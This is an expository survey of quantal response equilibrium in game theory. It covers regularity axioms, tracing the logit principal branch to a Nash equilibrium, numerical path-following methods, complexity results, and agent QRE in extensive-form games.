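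Comparing games gives a sharper test of QRE. Suppose a player's noise has the same distribution in two games that differ only in their payoffs, and the player's actions are ranked by how much their expected payoffs rise from the first game to the second. Haile and colleagues show that, under QRE, the player must choose one of the top k actions at least as often in the second game as in the first, for any k. The test doesn't require a formula for the noise, but it isn't a valid test of QRE if the noise distribution changes with the stakes.

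### Regular quantal response equilibrium

Goeree and colleagues responded to an early draft of this critique by restricting the response function directly. They call a quantal response function regular if it satisfies four axioms:

- Interiority: every action has positive probability.
- Continuity: the probabilities are continuous and differentiable functions of the expected payoffs.
- Responsiveness: if the expected payoff of an action rises and the others stay the same, its probability rises.
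- Monotonicity: an action with a higher expected payoff has a higher probability than one with a lower expected payoff.

A regular QRE is a fixed point of regular response functions. Monotonicity excludes the absurd profile above, in which both players usually choose their worse action. When the data come from a single game, only monotonicity restricts which profiles can be a regular QRE. Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, explain that responsiveness concerns changes in payoffs, while a single game reveals only one point of each player's response function. They draw on Goeree and Louis's result that a profile is a regular QRE for some response functions exactly when each player's action probabilities have the same order as the actions' expected payoffs.

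This makes the set of regular QRE easy to find. In the running game, player 1 must play X more than half the time if y is above 3/4 and less than half the time if y is below 3/4. Player 2 must play X more than half the time if x is above 1/20 and less than half the time if x is below 1/20. Apart from the points where a player is indifferent, the points that satisfy both conditions form three rectangles.

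| Player 1's probability of X | Player 2's probability of X | Share of all profiles |
|---|---|---|
| below 5% | below 50% | 2.5% |
| 5% to 50% | 50% to 75% | 11.25% |
| above 50% | above 75% | 12.5% |

Regular QRE thus excludes about 74% of all profiles without any formula for the noise. In the matching pennies game with a = 9, it allows only the sixth of the square in which player 1 plays Up at least half the time and player 2 plays Left between 1/6 and 1/2 of the time. With a = 0, player 1 must play Up at most half the time and player 2 must play Left between 1/2 and 2/3 of the time. The two regions share only the point where both players mix evenly, so an experiment that runs both versions can reject the theory even if the noise differs between them. Some games allow stronger conclusions. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2016) proves that each of four games with three actions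 per player has exactly one QRE for any given regular response functions. In one of these games, the QRE is uniform play for all such functions.

Additive noise with full support leads to regular response functions if the disturbances are interchangeable, meaning that their joint density stays the same when they are swapped. Independent and identically distributed noise has this property, but independent noise with unequal variances does not. Goeree and colleagues consider three actions worth 1, 2 and 3, with independent normal disturbances whose variance is 10 for the first action and 0.01 for the others. The first action is then chosen about 26% of the time, whenever its disturbance exceeds roughly 2, while the second almost never beats the third. The worst action is therefore chosen far more often than the second best. Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence that people behave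 this way.

It was an open question whether monotone noise models could produce every regular QRE of a game. They can when each player has two actions, provided that the players may have different amounts of noise. Velez and Brown (2019), in *The paradox of monotone structural QRE*, showed that this fails once some player has three actions. In their example, player 2 has a dominant action, and player 1's three actions all give player 1 the same payoff when player 2 takes it. Otherwise, player 1's second action gives a payoff 1 higher than the first, and the third gives a payoff 2 higher than the second. Suppose player 2 takes the dominant action 99% of the time, and player 1 plays the three actions with probabilities of 3%, 35% and 62%. These probabilities are in the same order as the actions' expected payoffs, so the profile is a regular QRE.

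In any logit equilibrium of this game, the second action has probability at most 1/3. Let r ≥ 1 be the ratio of the second action's probability to the first's. The third action's payoff advantage over the second is twice the second's advantage over the first, so the third action is r² times as likely as the second. If the second action has probability α, the three probabilities add up to α(1/r + 1 + r²) = 1. The sum in brackets is at least 3 for any r ≥ 1, so α is at most 1/3.

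The same limit applies to any interchangeable noise. Suppose three different disturbances are assigned to the three actions, with all six possible orders equally likely. The second action can win only if it gets the largest disturbance, which happens in two orders, or if it gets the middle one and the first action gets the largest, which happens in one. It wins in that third order only if its payoff advantage over the first action exceeds the difference between the two largest disturbances. But the third action's advantage over the second is greater still, so the second action then loses when it has the largest disturbance and the third action has the middle one. The second action therefore wins in at most two of the six orders. Velez and Brown extend the limit to all noise that guarantees monotone behaviour. A researcher who expects only that people favour better actions should therefore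 not assume that a noise model captures every pattern consistent with that expectation.

### Predictions as sets

Other work predicts the whole set of allowed profiles instead of a single profile. *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and colleagues, 2019) requires only that each player's choice probabilities have the same ranking as the expected payoffs. The resulting set contains every QRE that satisfies monotonicity, whatever its functional form. It also shrinks very quickly as the number of actions grows. For a given ranking of n payoffs, only one in n! of a player's mixed strategies has the right order, which is half of them with two actions and one in 24 with four.

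With two actions, however, the set is often too large to be very useful. Friedman and Mauersberger narrow it by adding three symmetry axioms to the four regularity axioms. The new axioms require that players with the same number of actions have the same response function, that choice probabilities depend on payoffs only through their differences, and that the names of the actions have no effect. Logit equilibria with the same λ for every player satisfy all seven axioms.

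For games with two actions per player, Friedman and Mauersberger prove that a regular QRE also satisfies symmetry exactly when the player with more at stake chooses the better action more often. A player's stake is the absolute difference between the expected payoffs of the two actions. Suppose player 1 in the running game plays X 45% of the time and player 2 plays X 60% of the time. Player 1 loses 12 by choosing the worse action and does so 45% of the time, while player 2 loses only 8 and does so 40% of the time. Regular QRE allows this profile, but symmetry excludes it. Over the whole square, symmetry reduces the share of allowed profiles from about 26% to about 17%.

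The assumption that both players respond alike is reasonable if an experimenter assigns people to the two roles at random. It is much less reasonable if one player has more experience. Friedman and Mauersberger also develop a version in which one player is noisier than the other.

### Regular noise that never disappears

The regularity axioms do not ensure that QRE approach Nash equilibria as λ grows. Zhang's counterexample is a player who follows the logit response half the time and chooses uniformly at random the other half. This response function satisfies all four axioms for any λ above zero, but with two actions it gives each a probability of at least 25%. In every Nash equilibrium of the running game, player 1 plays one of the actions at most 5% of the time, so the QRE of such players cannot come close to a Nash equilibrium. As λ grows, these QRE converge to x = 1/2 and y = 3/4. In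 the limit, player 2 still chooses Y a quarter of the time, although doing so loses 9.

Zhang fixes this with a condition called cumulativity. If action j has a higher expected payoff than action k, the ratio of k's probability to j's must go to zero as λ grows. Zhang shows that limits are again Nash equilibria under this condition. The logit response satisfies it because the ratio is exp(−λ(uⱼ − uₖ)). Additive noise with a fixed distribution also avoids the problem. Multiplying the payoffs by λ makes the gap between the best action and a worse one grow without bound while the noise stays the same, so the probability of the worse action goes to zero.

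The form of the noise affects which Nash equilibria can be limits as the noise disappears. In Velez and Brown's example, player 2 takes the dominant action in every Nash equilibrium, and player 1 may mix in any way. Regular QRE can approach the equilibrium in which player 1's probabilities are 3%, 35% and 62%, but monotone noise models cannot, because they never give the second action a probability above one third.

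## Tracing a path from uniform play to one Nash equilibrium

All three Nash equilibria of the running game are limits of logit equilibria, so taking limits does not by itself select one. McKelvey and Palfrey selected one by following the path of logit equilibria that starts at uniform play when λ = 0. This path is called the principal branch, and the Nash equilibrium it approaches as λ → ∞ is called the limiting logit equilibrium.

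In the diagram, the horizontal axis is λ and the vertical axis is player 1's probability of playing X in the running game. The o marks show the principal branch, and the + marks show the other logit equilibria.

```
1.0 |                                +   +   +   +   +
0.9 |                        +   +
0.8 |                      +
0.7 |                    +
0.6 |                   +
0.5 |o
0.4 |    o               + +
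0.3 |        o   o           +   +
0.2 |                o               +   +   +   +   +
0.1 |                   o
0.0 |                        o   o   o   o   o   o   o
     0               0.1             0.2             0.3
```

The principal branch ends at both players choosing Y, although X is the risk-dominant equilibrium. The other logit equilibria appear at a λ of about 0.121, where player 1 plays X 57% of the time and player 2 plays it 78%. From there, an upper arm leads to both players choosing X, and a lower arm leads to the mixed equilibrium.

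### Why the logit equilibria form smooth curves

A logit equilibrium of the running game is a point (λ, x, y) that satisfies two equations. The solutions of two equations in three unknowns usually form a curve, but the curve may cross itself or another curve. For example, the solutions of st = 0 are two lines that cross, and someone who follows one line to the crossing has three ways to continue. For any nonzero c, the solutions of st = c are two separate smooth curves.

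McKelvey and Palfrey used Sard's theorem to show that crossings are just as exceptional in games. The idea is easiest to see if player 1 receives a bonus b₁ for playing X and player 2 receives a bonus b₂ for doing so. Solving the two logit equations for the bonuses gives

b₁ = ln(x/(1 − x))/λ − (80y − 60)

b₂ = ln(y/(1 − y))/λ − (20x − 1).

Every point (λ, x, y) with λ above zero is therefore a logit equilibrium for exactly one pair of bonuses. These formulas define a smooth map from points to pairs, and the logit equilibria for a given pair are all the points that map to it. By Sard's theorem, the derivative of the map has full rank at all of these points for almost every pair. By the implicit function theorem, the points then form smooth curves that do not cross or end at any positive λ.

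The argument also works for larger games. A player with n actions has n − 1 independent logit equations, and bonuses on n − 1 of the actions are enough to solve them. Since any game is some other game plus bonuses, the exceptional payoff assignments have measure zero among all games. Zhang (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in normal form games*, used the related transversality theorem to reach the same conclusion for other response functions, provided they are twice continuously differentiable, monotone and cumulative.

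Exceptions arise only because λ varies while the payoffs stay fixed. *Logit Equilibrium as an Approximation of Nash Equilibrium* (Solan and Solan, 2019) fixes λ and lets the payoffs vary instead. The pairs of a game and one of its logit equilibria then always form a smooth surface, which approaches the corresponding set for Nash equilibria uniformly as λ grows.

### Why the principal branch ends at a Nash equilibrium

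For small λ the smoothed game has only one equilibrium, so exactly one curve leaves uniform play at λ = 0. In a generic game this curve continues towards infinite λ. It cannot return to λ = 0, because no other piece of curve reaches λ = 0. It cannot stop at a positive λ, because the curves have no endpoints there, and it cannot reach the boundary of the set of mixed strategies, because logit probabilities stay positive at any finite λ. It also cannot continue forever within a bounded range of λ, because it would have to pass arbitrarily close to some solution again and again, whereas near any solution there is only a single piece of curve.

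As λ goes to infinity, the limits of logit equilibria are Nash equilibria, and a generic game has finitely many of them. If the branch kept moving back and forth between two Nash equilibria, it would cross the space between them at ever higher values of λ. The limit points of those crossings would also have to be Nash equilibria. Since the equilibria are isolated, the branch must converge to one of them.

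A weaker result holds in every game, including the exceptional ones. A connected set of QRE always joins uniform play to at least one Nash equilibrium, but this set may branch and reach several. Zhang shows this using Browder's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that when one fixed-point problem changes continuously into another, a connected set of solutions joins the two. Herings and Peeters (2006), in *Homotopy Methods to Compute Equilibria in Game Theory*, identify this theorem as the reason that path-following methods work so generally.

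In a generic game, any logit equilibria off the principal branch lie on closed loops or on curves whose two ends both go to infinite λ. Bland and Turocy (2024) point out in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* that a curve with two such ends connects two Nash equilibria and must have at least one turning point, where λ stops falling and starts to rise. In the running game, the turning point is at λ = 0.121. Logit equilibria off the principal branch therefore appear and disappear in pairs, so the total number of logit equilibria, including the one on the principal branch, is odd at almost any λ. Counting the ends of paths in this way is also a standard way to prove that a generic game has an odd number of Nash equilibria.

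### When the principal branch turns back

The principal branch can have turning points too. Suppose player 1's payoff from a match on Y falls from 60 to 56 and the rest of the running game stays the same. The table traces the new game's principal branch from start to finish.

| Point on the branch | λ | Player 1's probability of X | Player 2's probability of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 50% | 50% |
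| | 0.1 | 28% | 61% |
| λ begins to fall | 0.1153 | 32% | 65% |
| λ begins to rise again | 0.1142 | 45% | 71% |
| | 0.12 | 68% | 82% |
| | 0.2 | 97% | 98% |

For λ between 0.1142 and 0.1153, the game has three logit equilibria, all on the principal branch, which now leads to both players choosing X. A separate curve appears at λ ≈ 0.129 and connects the other two Nash equilibria.

Raising λ step by step and solving again from the last solution can therefore go wrong. At λ = 0.11, player 1 plays X 28% of the time. If λ is then raised to 0.13 in one step, Newton's method applied to the equation for x converges to an equilibrium in which player 1 plays X 22% of the time. That equilibrium lies on the separate curve, and raising λ further leads to the mixed equilibrium instead of X. *Experimental continuation in nonlinear dynamics* (2024), a review of path-following methods, describes the same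 failure in general terms, explaining that there is no nearby solution at the new parameter value just beyond a turning point, and that the outcome depends on the step length where curves cross.

A safer method treats λ as another unknown and measures progress by arc length, the distance travelled along the curve. At a turning point the derivatives of x and y with respect to λ are infinite, but the curve still has a direction. The λ component of this direction passes through zero and changes sign, so the program can follow the curve back to lower values of λ. The principal branch of logit equilibria has finitely many turning points, a result that Zhang credits to Theodore Turocy, so beyond some value of λ the branch never turns back.

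### A game in which the path splits

Suppose two players each choose X or Y, and each gets 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. In Zhang's analysis of this game, the logit equilibria solve

x = 1/(1 + exp(λ(2y − 1)))

y = 1/(1 + exp(λ(2x − 1))).

Uniform play solves these equations at every λ, and when λ is small it is the only solution. Near uniform play, a small change in one player's probability of X changes the other's reply by λ/2 times as much in the opposite direction, so two rounds of replies multiply a small deviation by λ²/4. At λ = 2 this factor reaches 1, and two more curves of solutions split off. At λ = 3, the logit equilibria on these new curves have one player playing X 93% of the time and the other 7%. The three curves lead to the game's three Nash equilibria, and all three are connected to uniform play, so the path does not select any of them.

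A tiny asymmetry restores the selection, and its direction determines which equilibrium is selected. Suppose player 1 gets an extra 0.01 for playing X. Player 1 then plays X more than half the time at low λ, which makes X less attractive to player 2. Player 1's probability of playing X can't return to one half at any positive λ, because player 2 would then be indifferent and mix evenly, and the bonus would make player 1 prefer X. The branch must therefore end with player 1 choosing X and player 2 choosing Y. At λ = 2, player 1 already plays X about 62% of the time and player 2 about 38%. If the 0.01 bonus is for Y instead, the roles are reversed.

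The selection is guaranteed only for generic games, which is a real limitation because economists often study symmetric games, and these have measure zero among all games. Zhang found that the selection fails in every symmetric two-by-two game whose only symmetric Nash equilibrium is mixed, and these make up a quarter of all symmetric two-by-two games.

Zhang solves this problem by following only symmetric profiles, in which all players use the same mixed strategy. The two equations of the mismatch game then reduce to one, x = 1/(1 + exp(λ(2x − 1))), whose only solution is x = 1/2. In almost all symmetric games, exactly one curve of symmetric logit equilibria leads from uniform play to a symmetric Nash equilibrium. If the original principal branch does not split, all its profiles are already symmetric, so the restriction does not change it.

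The restriction makes sense when nothing distinguishes the players, since they then have no way to agree on who should choose X. The equilibrium it selects in the mismatch game gives each player only 0.5, while both asymmetric equilibria give each player 1. If the players have names, different histories or slightly different payoffs, there is much less reason to expect the symmetric equilibrium.

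### Following the branch numerically

McKelvey and Palfrey computed logit equilibria by searching over a grid, which runs into numerical problems at high λ. Turocy (2005), in *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence*, showed how to follow the branches efficiently with a predictor-corrector method. From a known point on a branch, the program uses the derivatives of the logit equations to find the branch's direction and takes a short step that way. The predicted point is slightly off the branch, so the program corrects it with Newton's method and repeats the process from the corrected point.

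At uniform play in the running game, X is worth 20 less than Y to player 1 and 9 more than Y to player 2. As λ rises from 0, the players' probabilities of X therefore initially change at rates of −5 and 2.25 per unit of λ. Extrapolating these rates to λ = 0.01 gives 45.0% for player 1 and 52.3% for player 2. These estimates are close enough that Newton's method converges almost immediately to the correct values, 45.4% and 52.0%.

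Gambit, a free software package for game theory, implements Turocy's method. Its first step has an arc length of 0.03. If Newton's method converges quickly, the program lengthens the next step by at most 10% under the default settings. If convergence is slow, it shortens the step. Lengthening the steps matters most at high λ, where the probabilities hardly change but λ must still increase a lot.

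No program can reach an infinite λ, so it needs a rule for stopping. Gambit stops when no player could gain more than a hundred-millionth of the game's payoff range by changing strategy. This rule does not directly limit the distance from the limiting equilibrium. In the sample run in Gambit's documentation, on a small game due to Reinhard Selten, the final λ is about 1.08 million. One player's probabilities are then 50.0011% and 49.9989%, and are still moving slowly towards one half.

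According to Bland and Turocy, calculating expected payoffs takes up most of the running time. To find the direction of the curve, the program has to compute how each action's payoff depends on the probabilities of the other players' actions, which requires going through every outcome of the game. A game with seven players and 21 actions each has 1.8 billion outcomes.

### Sampling in large games

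In *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent*, Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by sampling outcomes. Their algorithm, ADIDAS, starts from uniform play and gradually raises λ. At each λ, it measures how much every player could gain by switching to their best reply in the game with the entropy term. The sum of these gains is zero only at a logit equilibrium, so the algorithm reduces it by gradient descent, estimating payoffs from sampled play.

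Sampling introduces a bias, because the best reply to a sampled action can differ from the best reply to the opponent's whole strategy. In an example from Gemp and colleagues, player 2 takes one of two actions with equal probability. Player 1's first action pays 0 against both, the second pays 1 against one and −2 against the other, and the third pays −2 and 1. The first action is the best on average, but it is never the best reply to a single observed action. Smoothing reduces the bias. At a temperature of 1, logit replies to single observations put an average probability of 26% on the first action, compared with 45% for the logit reply to the true average payoffs. At a temperature of 10, both figures are about 34%. The bias is therefore worst near the end of the path, where the temperature is low.

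ADIDAS found approximate equilibria in games with up to seven players and 21 actions each, far larger than earlier general-purpose solvers could handle. One application ranked 21 programs that play the board game Diplomacy. The theory behind the method assumes that the principal branch has no crossings or turning points, which is false for the game with the payoff of 56. Even when the assumption holds, the sampled algorithm is not guaranteed to converge, because its gradients are biased. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (2023) removed the bias with a loss function whose sampled estimates are correct on average, and proved guarantees for algorithms that minimize it. For games with several moves, Hou reduces the computation needed for exact path-following by describing the game more compactly.

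### Harsanyi and Selten's tracing procedure

Harsanyi proposed the tracing procedure in 1975 as another way to reach a single equilibrium by continuous change, and it became part of his theory with Selten. The procedure starts from a prior, a belief about how likely each player is to take each action. At stage t = 0, all players choose their best replies to the prior. At each stage t, a player's payoff is (1 − t) times the expected payoff against the prior plus t times the expected payoff against the others' actual strategies. The procedure follows the equilibrium of this game as t rises to 1, where the game becomes the original one.

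Suppose the prior in the running game gives every action a probability of one half. Player 1's best reply is then Y and player 2's is X. As t rises, player 1 puts more weight on player 2's actual choice of X. At t = 1/2, player 1's weighted belief that player 2 plays X reaches the 75% threshold, and player 1 switches to X. Player 2 would switch to Y only if the weighted belief that player 1 plays X fell to 5%, which would not happen until t = 0.9. Player 1 therefore switches first, and both play X from then on.

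The tracing procedure thus selects X when it starts from an even prior, whereas logit smoothing selects Y when it starts from uniform play. Players in the tracing procedure always choose exact best replies, so only the thresholds of 75% and 5% matter. Logit players respond to the size of the payoff differences, and player 2 loses little by choosing the worse action when player 1 rarely plays X. At the start of the logit path, player 1 loses 20 by choosing the worse action and player 2 loses only 9, so player 1 moves towards Y faster than player 2 moves towards X.

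The tracing procedure needs a prior, and the choice of prior can determine the result. If the prior gives X a probability of 10% for player 1 and 30% for player 2, the path again starts with player 1 at Y and player 2 at X. But player 2 now reaches the 5% threshold at t = 0.5, before player 1 would reach the 75% threshold at about t = 0.64, and both end up at Y. Harsanyi and Selten's theory therefore has to supply a prior as well as a path. The logit method has no separate prior, but starting at uniform play is also an assumption, because it treats all listed actions as equally likely. Replacing the entropy term with relative entropy to a reference strategy would let the path start at that strategy, which would then have much the same role as a prior.

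*A Differentiable Homotopy to Compute Nash Equilibria of n-Person Games* (2001) proved that the tracing procedure also defines a unique path in a generic game. The path has corners where players start or stop using an action. A change of variables makes the path smooth, so the same kind of predictor-corrector method can follow it.

### How hard it is to find the end of the path

Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, proved that finding even one Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution must exist because a path that starts somewhere must end somewhere. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to this class and a fast algorithm for it would solve every other problem in the class quickly. No known algorithm solves all PPAD problems in time that grows only polynomially with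 their size.

Finding the equilibrium that a particular path selects appears to be much harder. In *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (2010), Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete for the tracing procedure, even with two players and even if an approximate equilibrium is enough. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains PPAD and is widely believed to be far larger.

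The proof starts from the problem of finding the end of the path that begins at a given point in a directed graph with 2ⁿ points. Each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, and small circuits compute where the arrows lead. It is easy to check that a point is the end of some path, but there is no obvious short way to check that it is the end of this path without following it. Goldberg and colleagues construct games in which the tracing procedure has to follow the same path. They also show that t can change direction exponentially many times, moving each time between values below 1/4 and above 3/4.

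Goldberg and colleagues do not analyse the logit path, although they suggest that PSPACE-completeness is a general principle for methods of this kind. Their proofs concern the worst case, and a computer can follow the principal branch of a small game in almost no time. They present their result as a critique of the tracing procedure. If no efficient algorithm can find the selected equilibrium in large games, it is hard to see how the players could reach it by reasoning through the same steps.

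## Games played in several moves

A game tree, or game in extensive form, shows the order of the moves and what each player knows when choosing. Points in the tree that a player cannot tell apart form an information set, and the player must choose in the same way at all of them. A behavioural strategy gives the probability of each action at each of a player's information sets. The results below assume perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did.

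In the tree below, an entrant stays out of a market or enters it on a small or large scale. The incumbent sees that the entrant has entered but not on what scale, so its two decision points form one information set. The entrant's payoff is listed first.

```
Entrant
  |-- Stay out ---------------------> 5, 4
  |-- Small entry --|-- Accommodate --> 6, 1
  |                 |-- Fight --------> 3, 2
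  |-- Large entry --|-- Accommodate --> 7, 1
                    |-- Fight --------> 0, 0
```

In one Nash equilibrium, the entrant enters on a large scale and the incumbent accommodates. In another, the entrant stays out because the incumbent would fight. Accommodating always gives the incumbent a payoff of 1, while fighting gives 2 against small entry and 0 against large entry. The threat to fight is therefore credible if the incumbent, after seeing entry, would believe that small entry is at least as likely as large. But Bayes' rule doesn't determine that belief, because entry has probability zero in the second equilibrium.

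David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced sequential equilibrium in 1982 to deal with such cases. A sequential equilibrium consists of strategies and beliefs such that every player's strategy is optimal at every information set given the beliefs, and the beliefs are consistent. Consistent beliefs are the limit of beliefs computed by Bayes' rule from strategies that use every action and converge to the equilibrium strategies. Cao and Dang (2025), in *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium*, point out that this definition gives no guidance on how to construct the converging strategies. In the entry game, consistency excludes no beliefs, because the probabilities of small and large entry can approach zero at any relative rate. Staying out is therefore part of a sequential equilibrium with any belief that makes small entry at least as likely as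 large.

### A separate decision-maker at each information set

McKelvey and Palfrey extended their theory to game trees in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998). In an agent quantal response equilibrium, a separate agent decides at each information set. The agents of one player share that player's payoffs but make mistakes independently, and each takes the mistakes of later agents into account. In the logit version, each agent responds by the logit rule to the expected payoffs of its actions, given that play has reached its information set. At any finite λ every action has positive probability, so play can reach every information set that chance moves don't rule out, and Bayes' rule determines the beliefs there.

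McKelvey and Palfrey showed that the logit version selects a single sequential equilibrium in generic game trees. As in simultaneous-move games, one branch starts from uniform play at λ = 0. Strategies and beliefs along this branch are bounded, so some sequence of them converges as λ grows. The limiting beliefs are consistent because they come from strategies that give every action positive probability. The limiting strategies are optimal because the probability of any action that remains worse than another goes to zero. Turocy (2010) notes in *Computing sequential equilibria using agent quantal response equilibria* that every such convergent sequence leads to a sequential equilibrium.

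The branch also converges to a single limit, even though the equilibria here need not be isolated. In the entry game, the incumbent may consider both scales equally likely and fight with any probability between 1/3 and 1, which gives an interval of sequential equilibria. The branch still converges because the logit equations contain only exponentials and ordinary arithmetic, and the coordinates of a solution curve of such equations eventually stop changing direction.

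### How two vanishing mistakes fix a belief

Let f be the probability that the incumbent fights. The entrant expects 6 − 3f from small entry and 7 − 7f from large entry, so small entry is exp(λ(4f − 1)) times as likely as large. At λ = 0, f is one half. As λ rises, small entry becomes more likely than large entry, and the incumbent then fights more than half the time, which makes large entry even less attractive. The branch never leaves this region, because small entry remains more likely as long as f is above 1/4.

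In the limit, the incumbent always fights and the entrant stays out. Small entry would lower the entrant's payoff by 2 and large entry by 5, so their probabilities fall roughly like exp(−2λ) and exp(−5λ). At λ = 3, the entrant chooses small entry about once in 260 times and large entry about once in 1.2 million. Both probabilities go to zero, but the ratio of small to large entry goes to infinity, so in the limit the incumbent is certain that any entry is small.

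If large entry gave a payoff of 4 instead of 0 when fought, it would give the entrant 1 more than small entry whatever the incumbent did. Logit incumbents would then become certain that entry was large, and would accommodate. Staying out for fear of a fight would still be a sequential equilibrium, but no sequence of agent logit equilibria would converge to it.

The limiting belief need not be certain. Cao and Dang analyse a version of Selten's horse, a tree with three players:

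- Player 1 chooses D or C. After C, player 2 chooses d or c, and c ends the game with 1 for everyone.
- After D or d, player 3 chooses L or R without knowing which of the two happened.
- After D, L gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and player 3 a payoff of 2, while R gives both nothing.
- After d, L gives players 1 and 2 a payoff of 4 each and player 3 nothing, while R gives player 3 a payoff of 1 and the others nothing.

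In every sequential equilibrium, players 1 and 2 choose C and c, and player 3 assigns D a probability of at most 1/3. Player 3 plays R, but may play L with probability up to 1/4 if the probability assigned to D is exactly 1/3.

The agent logit equilibria narrow this down to one belief. Let q be the probability that player 3 plays L. Choosing D lowers player 1's expected payoff by about 1 − 3q, and choosing d lowers player 2's by about 1 − 4q, so D is about exp(−λq) times as likely as d. If q stayed above some positive level as λ grew, player 3 would become certain that d had happened and would stop playing L. If q fell much faster than 1/λ, D and d would become equally likely, and player 3 would prefer L. So q falls like 0.69/λ, which keeps D about half as likely as d. In the limit, player 3 plays R and assigns D a probability of exactly 1/3, at which L and R are equally good.

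Beliefs that depend on ratios of tiny probabilities are awkward to compute. At λ = 200, the probability of large entry is about 10⁻⁴³⁴, which a computer's standard number format rounds to zero. Turocy's algorithm works with the logarithms of the probabilities, and the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of small entry to that of large entry is only 600. Cao and Dang object that some of these logarithms go to minus infinity, so the path is unbounded and the method may have trouble reaching the desired accuracy. They therefore developed another path-following method, also based on an entropy term.

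### Different trees for the same strategic choices

The normal form of a tree lists each player's complete plans and the resulting payoffs. The reduced normal form merges plans that differ only at points the player's own earlier moves rule out. The invariance principle holds that a theory's predictions should depend only on the reduced normal form. Agent quantal response equilibrium systematically violates this principle.

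Suppose the incumbent has to decide whether to fight before learning if anyone has entered. The players' plans and payoffs are the same as before, so the reduced normal form is unchanged. The table gives the probability that the incumbent fights in each tree, along the principal branch of logit equilibria.

| λ | Incumbent has seen entry | Incumbent decides in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
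| 1 | 66% | 55% |
| 3 | 95% | 57% |
| 10 | 100% | 51% |
| Limit | 100% | 50% |

An incumbent who chooses after seeing entry compares the full payoffs from fighting and accommodating, however unlikely entry was. If the incumbent decides in advance, the difference between those payoffs is multiplied by the probability of entry. That probability eventually falls roughly like exp(−λ/2), much faster than λ rises, so the incumbent again becomes about equally likely to fight or accommodate. The entrant still stays out, because small entry has an expected payoff of only 4.5 against an incumbent who fights half the time. Gambit traces branches in behavioural strategies for trees by default and in reduced normal-form strategies on request. Its sample run uses the reduced form, and the drift towards one half there has the same cause.

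Splitting one decision into two also changes the prediction. Suppose the entrant first decides whether to enter and then chooses the scale. At λ = 0 the entrant stays out half the time instead of a third, because uniform play gives equal weight to the two initial options. At λ = 1 the entrant stays out 78% of the time instead of 69%. The incumbent behaves the same way in both trees because the relative likelihood of small and large entry does not change. The limit as λ grows is also the same.

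Whether such differences count against the theory depends on its purpose. A standard of ideal rationality arguably should not depend on when a player fills in the same plan, but people may well behave differently in the two situations. In 1994 Schotter and colleagues published experiments with games that differed only in such inessential features of the tree. McKelvey and Palfrey found that their own predictions matched some of the results, whereas a theory that obeys the invariance principle predicts no difference between the games.

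### Limits that are not trembling-hand perfect

A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium survives some pattern of vanishingly rare mistakes, but limits of logit equilibria do not always. Suppose large entry is impossible and the incumbent again decides in advance. Fighting gives the incumbent a payoff 1 higher than accommodating if there is entry, and the same payoff if there is not. Any chance of entry makes fighting strictly better, so in a perfect equilibrium the incumbent must always fight. But in the logit limit it fights only half the time, because its expected loss from accommodating, multiplied by λ, goes to zero.

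In Cao and Dang's definitions, an action in the approximations to a perfect equilibrium must be very rare if it is worse than another by any amount. For a sequential equilibrium, it must be very rare only if it is worse by more than some fixed γ, which then goes to zero. Logit players meet this weaker requirement but can fail the stronger one, because they can keep choosing an action whose disadvantage disappears quickly enough.

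Cao and Dang cite a result by Blume and Zame that sequential and perfect equilibria coincide for generic payoffs in a given tree. The example is exceptional in this sense, since its payoffs after the entrant stays out are the same whatever the incumbent decided. Such ties are common in the reduced normal form of a tree, however, because when a game ends early, the plans for later moves don't affect the payoffs.

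Chen and Dang (2020), in *An extension of quantal response equilibrium and determination of perfect equilibrium*, dealt with this problem by applying logit responses to a perturbed game. Their path starts from any strategies that use every action and leads to a perfect equilibrium. Hou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria*, adapted a later variant to game trees. A number t falls from 1 to 0 along their path, and the precision is λ = exp(1/t − 1) − 1. Each player responds not to another player's actual strategy σ but to

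(1 − tε)σ + tη,

where η gives every plan a small positive weight and these weights add up to ε. Players thus always expect some mistakes. These expected mistakes become rarer only at about the rate 1/ln λ, so their effect on payoffs, multiplied by λ, grows without limit.

Suppose η gives entry a weight of 1% in the example without large entry. At λ = 10,000, t is about 0.098, so the incumbent expects entry with probability of about 0.098%. Multiplying this by λ gives 9.8, so the incumbent accommodates about once in 18,000 times. Without the perturbation, it would still accommodate about half the time.

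The weights can still affect the result. If large entry is possible again and both kinds of entry have the same weight in η, the path from uniform play still ends with the incumbent fighting half the time. This is a perfect equilibrium because equally likely mistakes of both kinds make the incumbent indifferent. With more weight on small entry, the incumbent always fights in the end, and with more weight on large entry, that outcome is impossible. The method guarantees a perfect equilibrium, but the analyst has to choose η and the starting point.

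### Describing plans by their sequences

The number of plans in the reduced normal form can grow exponentially with the size of the tree. A player who may have to move at any one of ten information sets, with two actions at each, has 1,024 plans. Hou and colleagues use the sequence form, which records only the sequences of actions that a player can take along a single path through the tree. The player in this example has 21 sequences, including the empty one. The unknowns are then the probabilities that the player's own choices assign to each sequence. At every information set, the probabilities of the sequences that continue from it must add up to the probability of the sequence leading there.

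The entropy term also has a compact form: the sum of the entropies of the choices at each information set, each weighted by the probability that the player's own earlier moves lead there. Hou and colleagues prove that this term gives the same equilibria as entropy over complete plans, provided that the starting strategies also come from independent choices at the information sets. The calculation therefore still follows the normal-form path, not the path of agent quantal response equilibrium.

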